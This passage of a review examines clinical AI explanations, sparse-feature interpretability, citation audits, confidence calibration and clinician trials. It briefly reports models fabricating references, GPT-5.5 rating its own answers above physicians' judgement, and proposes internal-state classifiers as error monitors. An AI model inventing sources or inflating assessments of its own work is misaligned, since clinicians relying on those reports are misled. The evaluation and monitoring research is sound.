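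| 16 clinicians | Similar past cases | Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% |
| 118 non-experts | Smallest change, compared with two kinds of heatmap | Better understanding, trust and satisfaction |

Ud Din and colleagues conclude that comparisons gave the most consistently positive results, possibly because they make clinicians weigh alternatives. That reason is plausible, but the evidence for the ranking is weak. The strongest direct test of different explanation types is the randomised study of 118 people who were not medical experts, and the review reports advantages in their ratings, not in diagnostic accuracy. Most other results come from separate studies with different tasks, so the type of explanation is only one of many differences between them.

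The studies are also small. The median number of participants was 10, and 33 studies had 10 or fewer. The review gives a total of 861 clinicians, but this includes the 118 non-experts, so the real number is at most 743. It rates 31 studies at high risk of bias, 13 at moderate risk and 8 at low risk. (These add up to 52, so one study is probably counted twice.)

The review's count of successes overstates the benefit of explanations. It lists 23 of the 34 studies that directly measured clinical decisions as positive, including the study of neurosurgeons. The neurosurgeons' accuracy rose by 6.0 points, but 5.2 of those points came from the AI's prediction alone, and the 0.8 points added by the heatmap were not statistically significant. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice. Two found that they helped, two found that they did harm, one found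 no effect and one had mixed results. The two that found a benefit both used comparisons designed to make clinicians reconsider, and one of these presented evidence for and against a diagnosis.

Clinicians' opinions of explanations are more favorable than the explanations' results. In 24 of the 33 studies that measured trust directly, explanations increased it. Rosenbacke and colleagues found more mixed effects in a systematic review, summarized in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025). Clear, short and clinically relevant explanations can raise clinicians' trust, while confusing or demanding ones can leave it unchanged or lower it. Neither result shows whether clinicians trusted the correct answers.

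Kelly and colleagues interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic about a model that uses patients' questionnaire answers to predict which of four treatments they need. The psychologists liked seeing which answers counted for and against a prediction, because this resembled their own reasoning. They were willing to trust the model for low-risk work, such as screening patients before an interview. The patient records were invented, and the interviews did not test whether the psychologists could spot a wrong prediction.

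These findings only partly apply to language models. The closest equivalent of a heatmap for text is highlighting influential words, which in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment made people accept more correct advice without making them better at rejecting wrong advice. The imaging programs also answered one fixed question at a time, whereas a language model's answer comes with arguments, which may matter more to the reader than any added display. The result most likely to apply to language models is that explanations can raise trust without helping clinicians catch errors, because it has appeared with several kinds of explanation and task. The advantage of comparisons is less certain because few studies support it, even in imaging.

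### Sparse features

A language model's internal state at each word is a long list of numbers (3,584 of them in Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model). Reading them one at a time is of little use, because each number helps to represent many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller program that rewrites the state x in a more readable form,

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ.

Each dᵢ is an entry in a large dictionary of directions, fᵢ is the strength of that entry in the current state, and b is a constant. Training makes the sum match x closely while keeping nearly all strengths at zero. The few entries that remain active are called sparse features. *Glyph* (2026) describes a research tool for finding patterns in clinical data. The tool uses a dictionary of 8,192 features and keeps only the strongest for each sample.

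A person or another language model then labels each feature based on the texts or images that activate it, so a label such as "high blood pressure" is an interpretation and can be wrong. Five clinicians working with the health technology company Doctolib reviewed the interpretations in *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which applies the method to medical search.

Features can contain useful information that the model does not use. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* that 10 features could recover up to 87.8% of the performance that medical image models' full representations achieve on later tasks. This shows that the features summarise the images well, but to find out whether a feature drives a model's answer, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes.

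### The preeclampsia example

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how features affect one another inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a replacement model in which 30 million features replace some of the original's components. For a given prompt, they computed how strongly the active features influenced each other and the next word, removed the weak links and grouped related features by hand. The resulting attribution graph runs from the prompt through intermediate features to the answer. It is incomplete because the replacement model does not match the original exactly and the graph does not explain what determines which earlier words the model draws on.

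In one prompt, a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. Asked which one other symptom to check for, Claude answered "visual disturbances". The prompt never mentions preeclampsia, but the graph passes through it:

1. The findings activate features for pregnancy, high blood pressure, abdominal pain and so on.
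2. These activate features for preeclampsia, with pregnancy contributing the most and blood pressure the next most. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders also become active.
3. The preeclampsia features activate features for its other signs, including visual disturbances and protein in the urine, Claude's two most likely answers.

The researchers then suppressed the preeclampsia features in the original model. The features for other signs of preeclampsia became inactive, and Claude's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease.

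This is good evidence that a representation of preeclampsia drove the answer. It also indicates that Claude's written rationale was faithful on this point, because the rationale gave suspected preeclampsia as the reason for its question. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes this route through the diagnosis as closer to understanding than a superficial one that would bypass it. But a model that had only learned that texts about preeclampsia often mention visual disturbances could have the same graph. The arrows represent causal effects between parts of the model, and they don't show that the model knows how the disease affects the eyes.

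Lindsey and colleagues call the example "a single, brief case study" with textbook symptoms. They chose it because their method worked on it, and they estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. In a less clear case, a 45-year-old man has fatigue, worsening breathlessness and swollen ankles, and Claude asks about chest pain. The swollen ankles and breathlessness activate features for heart failure, as expected. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, are also active, but none of the listed symptoms contributes much to them. A physician would most want to know whether Claude was weighing one diagnosis against the other, and the researchers could not tell.

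Labelling the features by hand also takes a lot of work. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) proposes giving the job to a language model, which would save time but add another source of mistakes.

### Changing the internals of medical models

Work from 2026 has applied such interventions to medical tasks, with limited success. Sadanandan and Behzadan collected 158 cases in which MedGemma 4B reversed its answer about an X-ray when they reworded the question without changing its meaning. They found one feature that tracked the wording. Removing its contribution undid an average of 45% of the shift between yes and no, and fully reversed 15% of the flipped answers. Holding the feature at a fixed level cut the rate of flips by 31% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. The feature is therefore one cause of the flips, but most flips also had other causes.

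In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to make models recognise more emergencies. Of their 400 patient vignettes, 144 described a hazard that needed action, and Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of these. The researchers found 3,695 sparse features associated with hazards and set the 20 strongest to the levels typical of detected cases. This corrected none of the 79 missed cases.

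The failure may be due to their dictionary, which they trained on only 62,662 words and word fragments. It had an average of 1,455 features active at a time, compared with about 77 in the dictionary used for MedGemma. Changing randomly chosen features had no effect either, so the intervention may have been too weak to test anything. The most successful of their four methods shifted the model's whole internal state in the direction that separated detected from missed hazards. It corrected 19 of the 79 missed cases but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had previously detected. They had calculated the direction from the same cases, so the method would probably do worse on new ones.

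The researchers also claim that the model "knows" about hazards it fails to report. A simple classifier using the model's internal state separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUC of 0.982, while the model's answers caught only 45% of the hazards. The researchers call this a gap of 53 percentage points, but an AUC and a detection rate are different measures, so one can't be subtracted from the other. When they interpreted the model's answers less strictly, the detection rate rose to 72.9%, so the model had probably reported many of the hazards first counted as missed.

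Differences in who wrote the cases may also have helped the classifier. One physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 benign ones were real patient messages. A classifier that could only tell these two sources apart would have an AUC of (132/144 + 188/256)/2, or 0.83. The result is still consistent with some unused knowledge in the model, but it doesn't establish how much.

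Other projects use sparse features to improve models. *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (2026) adjusts these features to reduce particular kinds of error in automatically written radiology reports, and *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) uses them during training so that risk models depend less on quirks of documentation. These methods are for developers and researchers. None of the work described here offers a tool that a physician could use to inspect a model's internals while treating a patient, although a vendor could have an unpublished one.

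Basu and colleagues suggest the simpler approach of running a classifier on the model's internal state as an independent monitor that flags likely errors for human review. This approach might reach physicians sooner, and they would not have to interpret any features. They would, however, need to know how often the monitor misses errors and how often it raises false alarms.

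## Cited sources and stated confidence

Clinical products often show sources with an answer and, less often, a statement of how confident the model is. Both give the clinician something to check, though neither shows how the model reached the answer. A citation is useful if the source supports the statement, and a confidence figure is useful if it is lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

### How a system finds and cites sources

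Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, describe CORA, a retrieval system they built for questions about skin disease. It works in six steps:

1. Before anyone asks a question, software splits the documents into short passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. CORA's documents are 72 European guidelines, a dermatology textbook and 7,936 case reports.
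2. When a question arrives, a language model chooses which documents to search and may split the question into two or three narrower ones.
3. The software turns the query into numbers too, and fetches the 50 closest matches.
4. The language model decides whether these contain enough to answer the question. If they don't, it names what is missing, rewrites the query and searches again, for up to three rounds.
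5. Another program re-ranks everything found and keeps the best ten passages.
6. A second language model receives the question and the ten passages, with instructions to answer only from them and to list the ones it used.

The model writes the list of sources in the last step, just as it writes a reasoning trace, so the list may not match what produced the answer. On 2,207 exam questions, GPT-5 was right 92.7% of the time without retrieval and 93.0% with it. It could have answered most of these questions without the retrieved passages, so its citations do not show where its answers came from. Retrieval helped more on 437 questions drawn from case reports that appeared after the models' training, raising Llama 4's accuracy from 51.3% to 62.2%.

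### Where retrieval goes wrong

Suppose a physician asks a model for the dose of an antibiotic for a patient with severe kidney disease. The search may return the wrong passage, such as one with the dose for patients with healthy kidneys, because the two passages use nearly the same words. The model may receive the right passage but misread it and give the dose for moderate kidney disease. Or it may give the correct dose from its training but cite a passage that supports only the use of the antibiotic for the patient's infection, not the dose.

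If the model misread the passage, the physician who checks the source will see that the numbers differ. If the passage doesn't mention the dose, she can't use it to confirm the answer, even though the answer is right. Citing the wrong passage is the hardest error to catch, because the passage gives the same dose as the answer and she has to notice that it concerns other patients.

Citations to a patient's own record can also fail because the cited entry comes from the wrong patient, hospital stay or time. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about hospital records, counts a claim as supported only if the entry is right on all three. For example, a potassium result from last year's admission does not support a statement about the patient's potassium today, even though the entry is real.

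A citation can also support a claim without being a good reason to act on it. *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. For example, a paper may support the claim that children who take paracetamol wheeze more often. But if viral infections explain the link, the paper is no reason to withhold the drug. A supporting citation therefore does not show that a model has distinguished an association from a causal effect.

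### What audits of citations found

The easiest check is whether the cited sources exist. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* checked the references in answers about surgery for hypospadias, a birth defect of the penis. Reviewers could verify all 47 references from OpenEvidence, a language-model product for clinicians, but they classed 13 of DeepSeek's 39 as fabricated. Most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's references named a guideline too vaguely to look up. Software can also check whether a cited paper belongs to the right medical field, as in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), but a paper from the right field may still not support the claim.

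In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a tool called SourceCheckup to check whether cited sources supported the statements they were cited for. They tested seven models on 800 medical questions, covering about 58,000 statement-source pairs. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers lacked full support, and some sources contradicted the answer. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of answers lacked full support. Doctors independently assessed the citations and confirmed the results.

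These two figures for GPT-4o suggest that unsupported statements cluster in certain answers. If the 30% of statements that lack support were spread at random, 51% of two-statement answers (1 − 0.7²) and 83% of five-statement answers would contain at least one. Most answers probably contain more than two statements, so some must have many unsupported statements and others none. A physician who finds one unsupported statement therefore has reason to doubt the rest of that answer.

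Two other audits also found that many citations did not fully support their claims. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined Google's AI Overviews for medical queries. Of 12,175 statements with a direct citation, a checking program found that 47.1% were supported by the cited source. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation, so only a third of the two groups combined had a supporting source. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested research agents on unsolved biomedical questions. Among 4,649 citations to real papers, 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. The last figure depends on which language model judges the citations, since a second model put it at 10.6%.

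How worrying these figures are depends on why support is incomplete. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, investigated this with 222 questions that a language model wrote from four US guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Fourteen models had to back every claim with an exact quotation. All of them received the same retrieved sections, so the differences between them do not come from the search. The table shows five of the models, with percentages of each model's claims:

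| Model | Has an exact quotation | Quotation supports at least part | Quotation supports all | Guideline text supports all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 97.3% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

For the last column, the researchers took the claims that lacked full support and searched the sections the model had read for better quotations. This raised Claude Opus 5's score from 37.1% to 85.1%, so most of its failures came from quoting too little rather than making false claims. For example, a claim might give a drug, a dose and an age limit while the quotation mentions only the drug. An audit that counts partial support as failure can therefore make answers look less accurate than they are. The physician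 still loses time opening the guideline to confirm the dose. A language model judged the support here too, and some of the claims still without full support may be true.

There is less evidence about products built for clinicians. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), Feng, Patel and colleagues asked 149 US physicians to compare answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. OpenEvidence did best on all five criteria. Its largest lead was on source quality, where the share of comparisons it won exceeded the share it lost by 38.8 percentage points.

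But in the main analysis the physicians did not see the citations, so they judged source quality from the text alone. The ranking was similar among physicians who did see them. Physicians hardly agreed on which answer was easier to verify (a kappa of 0.09, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). OpenEvidence also ran the survey and supplied most of the questions from its users. Of the 12,000 physicians it contacted, 1.2% completed the survey. In *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians in six countries, who were also the study's authors, rated most of OpenEvidence's answers as accurate too. None of these studies checked OpenEvidence's claims one by one against its sources, so they do not show how often its citations support its claims.

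### Forty-six physicians and CORA

Chanda and colleagues then tested how citations affect physicians' decisions. They gave 16 multiple-choice questions to each of 46 physicians from 21 countries who assess skin disease, for a total of 736 decisions. The physicians first answered each question alone. They then saw the answer from CORA, running on Llama 4 Scout, with the cited passages, and marked whether each passage supported that answer before keeping or changing their own. The researchers hid the names of the guidelines and textbook so that a source's reputation would not affect the ratings.

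Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. The reported counts imply the following breakdown:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| All | | 736 | 608 |

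Physicians corrected 110 errors and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. They made 17 of these 23 changes when CORA was wrong and 6 even though CORA agreed with their right answer. They accepted 64.3% of CORA's useful corrections (RAIR) and kept 64.6% of their own right answers when its advice was wrong (RSR).

Both rates varied greatly with how the physician had rated the citations:

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
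|---|---|---|
| Accepted CORA's right answer (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept own right answer (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When physicians saw support for a wrong answer, they gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. They accepted good advice that seemed supported only slightly more often (77% against 65%), a difference that chance could easily produce. Reading the citations therefore did little to protect them once a wrong answer appeared to have a source.

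Perceived support was still informative. When only the physician or only CORA was right, CORA was the one who was right in 121 of 144 cases with perceived support (84%) and in 50 of 75 without it (67%). CORA alone was right in 87.5% of all decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher by accepting every answer. The low RSR is a safety problem because it means physicians miss CORA's remaining errors, but it does not show that they would do better without citations.

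### Whether perceived support changed their minds

Chanda and colleagues write in their abstract that perceived support "increased" the adoption of correct advice. Their discussion concludes more narrowly that perceived support predicted whether physicians deferred. The design supports only the narrower claim, because the study did not assign the support ratings at random.

The whole pattern could be due to confounding by a physician's certainty about her first answer, since an unsure physician may be readier both to find a passage convincing and to change her mind. Suppose that in 17 of the 48 decisions where she was right and CORA wrong, the physician was guessing and would have switched to any other answer. In the other 31 she was certain and would have kept her answer whatever she read. If the guessing physicians saw support in 15 of their 17 cases and the certain ones in 8 of their 31,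 physicians would have kept the right answer in 8 of the 23 cases where they saw support and 23 of the 25 where they didn't. These are exactly the results in the table, even though in this example the ratings had no effect.

The influence could also run the other way. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already convinced by the answer may have rated its sources more favorably. The researchers reminded physicians above every item to rate the support whether or not they thought the answer was correct, which may have reduced this effect but may not have eliminated it.

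The RSR groups are also small. The 95% intervals run from 17% to 53% with perceived support and from 79% to 100% without it, so there is very probably some difference, but its size is uncertain. The intervals are probably too narrow, because they account for one physician making several decisions but not for several physicians facing the same wrong answer. Some answers marked wrong may also have had real support, if an exam's answer key disagreed with the European guidelines.

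No group reconsidered its answers without advice, so reconsidering alone could explain part of the rise in accuracy. There is some evidence against this, because no physician found the right answer on the second attempt in the 44 cases where the physician and CORA were both wrong. If reconsidering alone corrected many errors, it should have corrected a few of these. But these questions were probably harder than average, and CORA's advice may have reassured physicians who had chosen the same wrong answer.

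Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which citations raised people's trust in a model's answers even when the citations were chosen at random. This result makes a causal effect more plausible, but the participants weren't experts, and the experiment measured stated trust, not decisions.

A randomised experiment would settle the question. Researchers would plant wrong answers and randomly choose whether a physician sees each one with a passage that is merely on topic, a passage that contradicts it, or no citation. They would do the same with right answers, but also include passages that support them. Another group would answer twice without advice. If the RSR were lower with an on-topic passage than with no citation, the passage must have caused the difference. Some physicians should also see the sources without having to rate them, because rating makes people read more closely than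 they might on a ward.

To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between an RSR of 50% and one of 70%, such an experiment needs about 93 decisions per group in which the physician starts out right and the advice is wrong. In the CORA study, physicians started out right in about half of the cases where CORA was wrong. At that rate, each group would need roughly 180 planted errors, and more to allow for repeated decisions by the same physician.

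### Measuring calibration

A model's confidence is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far it falls short. One sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of all answers:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

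Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 15 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 0 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 0, or 12 points. The model is overconfident, and 12 of its 25 errors have a stated confidence of 95%.

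Stated confidence can help a clinician decide which answers to check only if it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A low ECE doesn't guarantee this. This model is right 75% of the time, so if it stated 75% confidence for every answer, its ECE would be zero, but a clinician couldn't use the figure to choose which answers to check. The AUC can measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, as it does for risk predictions, and for the answers in the table it is 0.59, little better than chance.

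### Getting a confidence figure from a language model

The simplest way to find out how confident a model is in an answer is to ask it. A reply in words is vague, because one clinician may take "probably" to mean 60% and another 90%. A percentage looks more exact, but the model generates it like any other text, so it need not match how often the model is wrong.

*A Multi-faceted Analysis of Cognitive Abilities* (Jeon and Lee, 2025) tested the stated confidence of MedGemma 27B and the general model Gemma 3 27B. The models searched 50 trial reports for sentences that met the items of CONSORT, a checklist for reporting randomised trials. Both were markedly overconfident, especially when the prompt told them to play an expert auditor.

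Part of that overconfidence may come from the scoring. The researchers compared the sentences a model picked with those that experts had picked, using a threshold so strict that all the scores were low. A reasonable choice could therefore count as a failure and make the model's confidence look excessive. The task also differs from advising on a patient, so the error may not be the same size in that setting.

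A model's assessment of its own work can also be biased. Feng and colleagues had language models repeat the physicians' comparisons with the source of each answer hidden. GPT-5.5 rated its own answers highly for accuracy, although physicians had ranked them last. The models' preferences were also more extreme than the physicians'.

Software can put the same question to the model several times and count how often the answers agree, instead of asking the model for a rating. This works well for multiple-choice questions, but with free text, different wordings of the same diagnosis look like disagreement. If a model answers "heart attack" five times in ten runs, "myocardial infarction" three times and "pulmonary embolism" twice, the most common wording appears in only 50% of runs. But the first two terms mean the same thing, so the model gives the same diagnosis in 80% of runs.

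Semantic entropy corrects for this by grouping answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are:

H = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c,

where p_c is the share of answers in group c. In the example, H = −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or 0.50. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same and 2.30 if all ten differed. Another language model usually does the grouping, and it can make mistakes. "Give 5 mg" and "give 50 mg" are nearly the same sentence but very different advice.

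Both methods take several times as much computing as a single answer, and both miss errors that the model makes every time. In the test with statements about clinical trials, models usually repeated their wrong answers when asked again. Retrieval can also cause repeated errors. If the search returns the dose for patients with healthy kidneys, all ten answers may give that dose, and the semantic entropy will be zero. A wrong diagnosis that the physician types into her question could also lead the model to make the same mistake in every run.

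A system can use any of these scores to abstain, meaning it withholds an answer when its confidence is too low. In the calibration example, a system that answered only at 95% confidence would leave 40 of the 100 questions unanswered and raise its accuracy only from 75% to 80%. Abstention is worthwhile only if the score separates right answers from wrong ones better than that.

A system that retrieves sources can also abstain when its search finds too little evidence. CORA rated its evidence sufficient for only 45.5% of 4,855 exam questions, so a product that abstained on the rest would leave more than half unanswered. Chanda and colleagues excluded the questions with insufficient evidence from their comparisons and from the experiment with physicians. Their results therefore apply to the questions that passed, and citations may be worse on others.

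### What people do when they see confidence

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of telling people how reliable an AI system is. The 272 participants were US adults recruited online, not clinicians. They guessed whether people in census data earned more than $80,000 a year, and most had help from a prediction program that was right 80% of the time. Everyone made 40 scored guesses and learned after each one whether it was right.

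One group saw only the program's prediction, and another also learned that its overall accuracy was 80%. A third group saw the program's confidence in each prediction. A fourth saw the overall accuracy and how often the program had been right about similar people. To calculate its accuracy for similar people, the researchers trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about a person's features, to group cases by how often the program tended to make mistakes.

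The program was wrong in 8 of the 40 cases. The researchers chose these so that the reliability figures were suitably low in four of them and misleadingly high in the other four. The odds in the table are relative to the group that saw only the prediction:

| What participants saw | Average score | Odds of following right advice | Odds of following wrong advice, low figure | Odds of following wrong advice, high figure |
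|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.31 |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% | 2.06 | 0.61 | 2.79 |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 2.23 | 0.55 | 1.88 |

Telling people the overall accuracy hardly changed their scores, which makes sense because the figure is the same for every case. Confidence and accuracy on similar cases varied from case to case, and people followed them. They accepted more right advice and rejected more wrong advice when the figure was low, but also accepted more wrong advice when it was high. Participants were randomly assigned to one of the four AI displays, so these results, unlike the ratings in the CORA study, show that the displays caused the differences in behaviour.

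The evidence for better scores is weaker. Only the last two groups scored significantly higher than people without AI, and that comparison was not randomised because the researchers collected the data for people without AI separately. Compared with the group that saw only the prediction, the group shown confidence scored 3.5 points higher and the group shown similar cases scored 2.5 points higher. The standard error was about 1.7 points, so the first gain is borderline and the second could be due to chance.

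*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) presents a 272-participant study as a lesson for physicians. Its abstract says that information about similar past cases helped and was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results do not support the second claim. In those cases, people who saw the AI's accuracy on similar cases were more likely to follow its wrong advice than people who saw only its prediction. They were somewhat less likely to do so than people who saw its confidence, but that difference was not statistically significant. The abstract also does not mention that showing confidence worked at least as well overall as showing accuracy on similar cases.

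Physicians know far more about diagnosis than most people know about strangers' incomes, so they may depend less on such a figure. But unlike these participants, they rarely learn within seconds whether a decision was right, so they have less chance to discover that a display is misleading. To show a language model's accuracy on similar cases, a hospital would need many past questions with confirmed answers and a way to decide which of them resemble the new one. If that method matched two patients with pneumonia but ignored that only one had severe kidney disease, the figure could be high for a dose that the model gets wrong.

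## What physicians do with right and wrong advice

In an early randomised trial, physicians with access to a language model were hardly better at diagnosis than physicians without one (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*). Fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders scored each physician's differential diagnosis, the evidence given for and against it, and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% interval −4 to 8).

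GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than physicians who worked without it. Its score was 92%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Physicians who had access to GPT-4 did not gain most of that advantage. They may not have asked the model the right question, or they may have read the right diagnosis and kept their own, and the scores cannot show which. Later experiments that showed every physician the model's answer found larger gains, about 12 points both for radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning and for physicians who used CORA.

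### A safety net in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year instead of a medical degree. Its tool, AI Consult, sends the patient's record to GPT-4o whenever a clinical officer finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. A green mark means the model found no problem, and a yellow bell marks an optional comment. A red alert opens a window that the officer must acknowledge, but the officer can then leave the decision unchanged.

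In early 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 40,000 visits. Independent physicians who knew nothing about the tool rated the notes from 5,666 of them. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The reported figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in roughly 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in roughly 48% with it and 55% without.

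The raters saw only the notes, and AI Consult also prompts clinicians to write fuller notes. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better notes rather than better care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the raters.

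A second trial at Penda measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the trial did not establish a benefit. The researchers estimate that the effect lies between 13 fewer failures and 1 more failure per 1,000 patients.

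The percentages point slightly towards harm, while the adjusted odds ratio points towards benefit. The uneven split of patients within clinics probably explains the reversal. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the control group, while another contributed 90 to the AI group and 585 to the control group. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, this imbalance distorts the crude comparison, much as severity did among the thousand hospital patients. Adjustment is the right response, but a result that changes direction when adjusted is weak evidence of a benefit.

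NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), a summary from a research centre involved in the trial, emphasises a different result. Expert reviewers, again rating notes, more often judged the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the AI group (odds ratios of 1.74 and 1.71). The trial found no clear difference in how clinicians prescribed antibiotics or malaria drugs, though those comparisons included few patients.

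A tool can still matter greatly to a few patients without visibly changing a 2% failure rate. Michigan Public (2026) reports that one clinical officer credits AI Consult with helping her find a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. Even if the officer had missed the defect, a 14-day follow-up might not have recorded the infant as a treatment failure.

### Good alerts that clinicians did not follow

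The alerts may have had only a small effect on patients partly because clinicians often did not act on them. In the randomised trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians fully followed 195 of the 1,000, partly followed 573 and ignored 232. The panel considered 716 of these decisions unjustified. Since only 82 alerts were less satisfactory, at least 634 of the 918 good ones (69%) led to unjustified decisions.

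A red alert appears after the clinician has entered her own decision, so these figures give a rough idea of RAIR, the share of useful corrections that clinicians accept. If only full adherence counts as acceptance, clinicians accepted at most 21% of the good alerts (195 of 918). If partial adherence also counts, they accepted at most 84%. The true figure depends on whether those who partly adhered followed the part that mattered. An appropriate suggestion can also be impractical, for example if the patient can't pay for the test.

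Korom and colleagues saw the same problem in the first month of the earlier rollout. For clinicians without access, the software ran silently and logged the alerts it would have shown. Clinicians who saw the alerts left only slightly fewer red problems in the final record than those who did not, although Penda's reviewers found the alerts generally good.

Clinicians may also have failed to act on alerts for reasons other than distrust. Some wrote their notes after the patient had left to collect medicines, so the alert came too late to be useful. Others may not have read it. Penda responded by coaching clinicians and showing them how often they left problems unresolved, and the tool's effect on errors grew. The later trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may help explain why clinicians fully followed so few alerts.

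Physicians also reject good advice when they have time to consider it. In the CORA study, they rejected more than a third of the useful corrections, even though they had the supporting passages in front of them.

### Planted errors and trained physicians

Qazi and colleagues studied the opposite failure in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Their trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources.

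The researchers randomly divided the physicians into two groups of 22. One group could see the model's original recommendations. The other group could see the same recommendations, but with errors that the researchers had inserted in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in scored the participants' diagnostic reasoning.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
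|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The preprint gives a 95% interval of 8.3 to 19.7 points for the difference in reasoning scores.

The average understates the effect of a wrong recommendation because it includes three cases without errors. If scores on those cases were unaffected, scores on the other three fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those participants, their scores on the flawed cases fell by about 40 points.

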